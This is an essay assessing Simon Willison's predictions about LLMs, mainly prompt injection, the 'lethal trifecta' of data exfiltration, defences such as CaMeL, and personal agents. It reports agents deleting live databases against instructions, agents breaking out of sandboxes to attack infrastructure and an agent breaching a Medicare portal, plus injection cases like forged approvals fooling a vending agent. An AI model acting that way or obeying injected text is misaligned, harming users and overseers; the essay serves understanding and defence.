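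Models can look less capable in more formal tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. This is compatible with Willison's experience, since he chooses tasks that suit the model and knows enough to correct it. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Programmers with a clear task and a good set of tests no longer have to judge models by vibes, but choosing a model for general use still involves a good deal of intuition.

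### Tips, threats and the December effect

The odd prompting tricks in the 2023 review show why feel is a poor guide to judging models. ChatGPT sometimes left parts of a program for the user to fill in, and people reported that it wrote the whole program if they said they had no fingers. Others offered it cash tips or told it their careers depended on the answer. Willison wrote that these tricks were dumb but worked.

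There was at least some measured evidence for the theory that ChatGPT gets lazy in December. In a post of 11 December, Willison (2023) quoted the developer Rob Lynch, who had sent GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request under two system prompts, one giving the date as May and the other as December. The 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 in length, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% less. Lynch's t-test put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at less than one in four million.

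Willison's "maybe" was the right answer. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports an objection from Ian Arawjo, a Harvard researcher, that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the normal distribution a t-test assumes. Lynch had also used only one request, and a shorter program is not necessarily a worse one. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* presents the theory as unproven. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints of laziness and said it had not intended any such change, but it did not confirm a seasonal cause.

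He was less careful about tips. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested tips and threats on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that neither generally made a significant difference to a model's score. Results on some individual questions did improve or worsen, but nobody could have predicted which, so a user who tries a tip once and gets a better answer can easily conclude, wrongly, that tips help. Wording can still matter a great deal, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with the sentence hidden in a long document, but finding out when it matters requires testing.

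### Lost work

In 2023 Willison was certain that some people had already lost work because of LLMs, though he had only anecdotes, and he hoped journalists would investigate in 2024. He was undecided about the effect on programmers. A model that writes code threatens their jobs, but they are also better placed than anyone to use it. He compared the models to "weird coding interns" who need an expert to direct them.

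There is now systematic evidence on programmers' jobs from Chen and Stratton, who could not attribute any significant change in employment to AI tools. At firms that adopted coding agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but their results are consistent with a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs. Their method would also miss a decline that affected adopters and other firms equally.

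Companies can also lay off programmers because of AI even when AI isn't doing their work. In January 2026 Willison quoted Adam Wathan, the head of Tailwind Labs, who had just laid off 75% of its engineers. The company makes Tailwind, a free tool for designing web pages. The tool was more popular than ever, but visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, as programmers could ask a model how to use it instead. Revenue had fallen by close to 80%, because the documentation was where people learned of the company's paid products.

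That month Willison predicted that within three years it would be clear whether cheaper code would devalue programmers or create so much demand for software that they became more valuable. He hoped for the second outcome and thought things were heading that way. In Willison (2026), *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, he argues that engineers still have to decide what to build, weigh the trade-offs and make sure the result is fast and secure. He says only the typing is fading away, though many programmers enjoyed that part most. He had earlier predicted that mid-career engineers would suffer most, but he now thinks it may be beginners.

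Chen and Stratton's results come from firms that produce software, so they reveal little about the copywriters, artists and translators Willison worried about in 2023. His 2025 review has no section on them. His claim that some had lost work was modest and probably true, but his anecdotes do not show how many.

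## Gullibility, prompt injection and the forecast about agents

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an online lentil soup recipe. The cook has added a line telling any AI that reads the page to call this the best soup recipe on the internet. If the assistant does so, the user gets the cook's boast as though it were the assistant's own opinion. This is a harmless case of prompt injection, the weakness that Willison named in 2022.

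### Why models follow strangers' instructions

A chatbot's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page into one long sequence of tokens. The software can mark where the page begins and ends, and developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but the software does not prevent it from doing so. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that LLMs cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Their usefulness comes from following instructions in ordinary language, but they will follow such instructions from anyone.

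Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which programmers can reliably prevent by sending the database its command and the visitor's data separately. The database then never treats the data as a command. An LLM has no separate channel for data.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model into breaking its maker's rules. In prompt injection, the author of a page the model reads attacks the user. Willison has complained that people now use his term for both, which makes the danger sound trivial, since few people care whether someone can trick a chatbot into being rude. Protection against jailbreaks may not help against injection, because an injected instruction can ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, that would be fine if the user had asked for it.

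### The argument from gullibility

The 2023 review treats prompt injection as one case of a wider fault. Models, Willison wrote, "believe" whatever is in their training data, then their fine-tuning data, then the prompt. From this he built his argument about agents, in the 2023 sense of systems that go away and act on someone's behalf:

1. A model believes what people give it.
2. It has to, or it would be no use as a tool.
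3. An assistant that acts for someone must doubt some of what it reads. A human assistant who believed everybody would not be much help.
4. It may be impossible to solve gullibility fully without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost any job a person can.
5. So useful agents may be a long way off.

Willison also used the argument to explain why he had seen many exciting prototypes that year but few, if any, agents in regular use.

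Gullibility is a wider problem than prompt injection because it can cause errors without an attacker. In December 2024 Google Search described "Encanto 2", a film that does not exist, because it had summarised an imaginary listing from a fan fiction wiki. Willison gave this as an example of gullibility in his 2024 review. Google's model treated a false statement as true, whereas the assistant in the soup recipe example followed an instruction. A defence that stopped models from following instructions in web pages would not have prevented the Encanto 2 error.

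An experiment at the *Wall Street Journal* involved both. Anthropic had let the newspaper's reporters use a vending machine run by AI agents, and Willison and the host Bryan Cantrill recalled what happened on the technology podcast Oxide and Friends. Within a day the reporters got the machine to order PlayStation 5s and a fish. When it responded that it was not supposed to do such things, they told it that the chief executive had just approved them. They also forged board minutes to have the chief executive removed.

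The first three steps of the argument have held up well. The fourth is hard to test, and Willison said only that he was beginning to suspect it. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is the weak point, because it assumes that an agent must be almost impossible to fool before it is useful. People employ human assistants who sometimes fall for frauds, but they limit what a new assistant may sign or spend and check the work.

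### "Agents fail to happen, again"

In his 2024 review, Willison repeated the argument and reported "precious little progress" on prompt injection. He now thought the most popular idea of an agent depended on AGI. He was also tired of the word "agent", having collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter.

Ten days later, in January 2025, he made a one-year forecast under the heading "Agents fail to happen, again", collected in *predictions* (Willison, 2026). He used what he calls the travel agent definition, an assistant that goes out into the world and acts semi-independently for its user, for instance by booking flights. He thought it a very bad idea to let the models of the day decide how to spend money, because they were too unreliable and, more importantly, too gullible. They might buy from the first website that claimed to have the best bargains. He expressly exempted coding and research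 assistants, which he said already worked.

Willison's own verdicts on this forecast vary. In the 2025 review he called it "half right". A few days later, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had done "very badly", but he meant his whole set of predictions. The set included a prediction that a film made with generative AI would win an Oscar within six years, and he had since learned that such a film had already won. On Oxide and Friends, Cantrill called the agents forecast "right on the money" because Willison had separated coding and research from everything else. Willison replied that he had been wrong to say 2025 would not be the year of agents, but had "nailed" the distinction.

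Cantrill's is the fairer grade for the January 2025 forecast, which exempted the two kinds of agent that succeeded. The 2023 forecast had no exemptions, so it deserves a lower grade.

### A change of definition

In September 2025 Willison settled on a definition of an agent as an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. This definition is much easier to meet. ChatGPT Code Interpreter, which runs and corrects its own programs, already met it when he praised the tool in the 2023 review. By this definition, useful agents already existed when he suggested they might be far off, so part of his change of mind is only a change in what he means by the word.

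The rest is real, because some coding agents also meet the 2023 definition. Willison can give Claude Code's web version a task from his phone and leave it to work, and it submits the finished changes for his approval. He pointed out on Oxide and Friends that Claude Code is a general-purpose agent, able to do anything that one can automate by typing commands into a terminal. The assistant that deals with strangers and spends its user's money had not arrived by the end of 2025.

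### How gullible agents became useful

Coding agents worked well even though nobody had solved gullibility by then, so the argument's final step had failed, at least for programming. This is partly because programmers can run the code and see many of the mistakes, and partly because they can undo the damage, since they keep every earlier version of their code in a system called Git. Willison said that coding agents work so well because code is reversible, and that where a mistake is permanent, "everything goes to pieces". Cantrill mentioned agents that had deleted companies' live databases despite instructions, in capitals, not to touch them.

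Sandboxes help too. Claude Code's web version runs on Anthropic's computers, so a hijacked agent can't wipe the user's own machine. Most coding agents also ask for permission before almost every action. Willison has tried agents that control a web browser, but only a few times and under very close supervision.

Constant requests for permission are tiresome, however, and programmers can turn them off by using what is known as YOLO ("you only live once") mode. Willison says an agent feels like a completely different product without the safety checks, and that he uses it this way all the time despite knowing the risks. Agents are therefore useful partly because people accept a danger that he assumed, in his 2023 argument, would put them off.

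### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison described the most dangerous kind of agent. He calls it the lethal trifecta, and it combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send information out.

An attacker who can get such an agent to read a message may be able to make it fetch the private data and send it to them. An email assistant, which anyone can write to, has all three features. A tool that connected agents to the code-hosting site GitHub also had them. It could read private code and public bug reports, which strangers can file, and it could publish changes where outsiders would see them.

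Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found this weakness between April 2023 and June 2025, among them ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data got out. This stopped the theft but left the models as gullible as before, which suggests that users should never give one agent all three abilities. Companies cannot enforce that rule for people who connect tools from different makers themselves.

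The rule is harder to follow with the latest models, which find their own ways to complete tasks. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to fix a display fault in a web browser, it built its own screenshot tool and set up a small server to record what the browser was doing. Such an agent may also find a way to send data out that its user never thought to block.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that follows a stranger's instruction to delete files or buy something does harm without leaking private data.

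### The disaster that has not quite happened

Many coding agents have all three abilities, and Willison takes his explanation for why people run them anyway from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had known for years about the faulty seal that destroyed it, but shuttles kept landing safely, so NASA stopped taking the fault seriously. Rehberger argues that AI users are becoming complacent in the same way each day that an insecure agent does no harm.

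In January 2026 Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The worst version he could imagine was a prompt injection that spreads by itself, infecting programmers' computers and adding itself to the software they publish. He admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it never comes. In September he told an audience in San Jose that despite a lot of noise about agent security, the disaster he had in mind, with hijacked coding agents doing real economic damage, "hasn't really played out". The forecast period ends in about a month.

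A forecast based on normalised risk is hard to test, because a year without serious damage counts as a sign that people are growing careless rather than as evidence against the forecast. The attacks that researchers keep finding are better evidence that the danger is real, but they do not show how soon criminals will use one to do serious damage.

Willison had also predicted that sandboxing would be solved in 2026. By his count, around 40 of the 277 sessions at the San Jose conference touched on sandboxes or agent security, which shows that people are working on the problem but not that they have solved it.

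The agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 had not been tricked into it. In the same talk, Willison described agents that broke out of their sandboxes during training and attacked public infrastructure, which he traced to training that rewards a model for reaching a goal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Willison's 2023 argument about gullible agents does not cover this kind of failure, because a perfectly sceptical agent could still break into someone else's computer to reach its goal.

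### Defences in late 2026

Some defences aim to make the model harder to fool, by training it to favour trusted instructions or by adding a second program that looks for attacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, finds that these defences reduce the risk but are not a general solution. Researchers had tested the training method mainly on standalone models, not on agents in use. A detector's performance depends on which attacks the test includes and how much legitimate work the detector blocks.

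Other defences limit what the model can do if it is fooled. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other processes the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can, for example, refuse to send a private file to an address found on a web page. This protection does not depend on either model detecting the malicious instructions.

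CaMeL also has limits. Someone has to write the rules about what data may go where, and the approach works less well for agents that must decide each step from what they have just read. It also doesn't make a model less gullible. The assistant in the soup example could still repeat the cook's boast, because a misleading summary doesn't break any rule about tools. Willison considers CaMeL promising for developers but no help to people who combine tools themselves.

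Testing the first kind of defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker will study the defence and adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, cites a 2026 USENIX Security paper, *The attacker moves second*. According to that paper's subtitle, stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can make more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. That the actual rate was only 63.0% suggests that almost all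 attacks failed in some of the test situations and succeeded fairly easily in others. These figures are a year old, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

One can reasonably argue that the problem is becoming manageable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes an earlier benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time. The two tests used different attacks and standards of success, so the drop from a quarter to 4.7% isn't a measured improvement. But some benchmarks are now close to saturation, meaning they have little left to measure. Banks tolerate some card fraud, and a company might accept a small rate of successful attacks on its agents if each did little damage and the company could reverse it.

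Those who consider the problem unsolved reply that attackers, unlike random faults, can keep trying until something gets through, or send the same message to many people at once. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. If an attack works on one agent in a hundred, emailing it to a million agents will hijack 10,000.

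Better models may not solve prompt injection either. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, concludes that the problem is "quite far from solved" despite near-saturated benchmarks. More capable models are also better at composing attacks. The paper recommends several layers of defence rather than relying on tougher models alone. The fourth step of Willison's argument left open whether gullibility would disappear as AI approaches human ability, and these findings count against simply expecting that it will.

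A low attack rate is therefore reassuring for an agent that edits code in a sandbox, where a programmer can discard bad work, but much less so for one that handles email and money.

### Personal agents

Such agents are now on sale. In his September talk Willison traced their popularity to an obscure open-source project that began in November 2025 and set off a craze for personal agents, with people going to parties to install them. Large companies followed, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in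 the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

Dots closely resemble the travel agent that Willison doubted, including its access to a credit card. A user who connects an email account gives the agent private data, messages from strangers and a way to send information out, which together make up the lethal trifecta. Permission to buy things adds a danger that the trifecta doesn't cover.

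When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, with an agent that can act on web pages, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described several layers of protection but called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison agreed and remained uneasy about such browsers, especially when used by people less paranoid than he is. Dots require at least as much trust as Atlas did, and they can act without waiting for a request.

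Willison doubted that such agents would be useful in practice, and 10 million accounts don't show whether they are. Opening an account takes a few minutes, and the total doesn't show how many people let the agent spend their money or how often it spends that money well. The accounts do show that companies were selling such agents, and that people wanted them, less than three years after his 2023 forecast of "quite a while".
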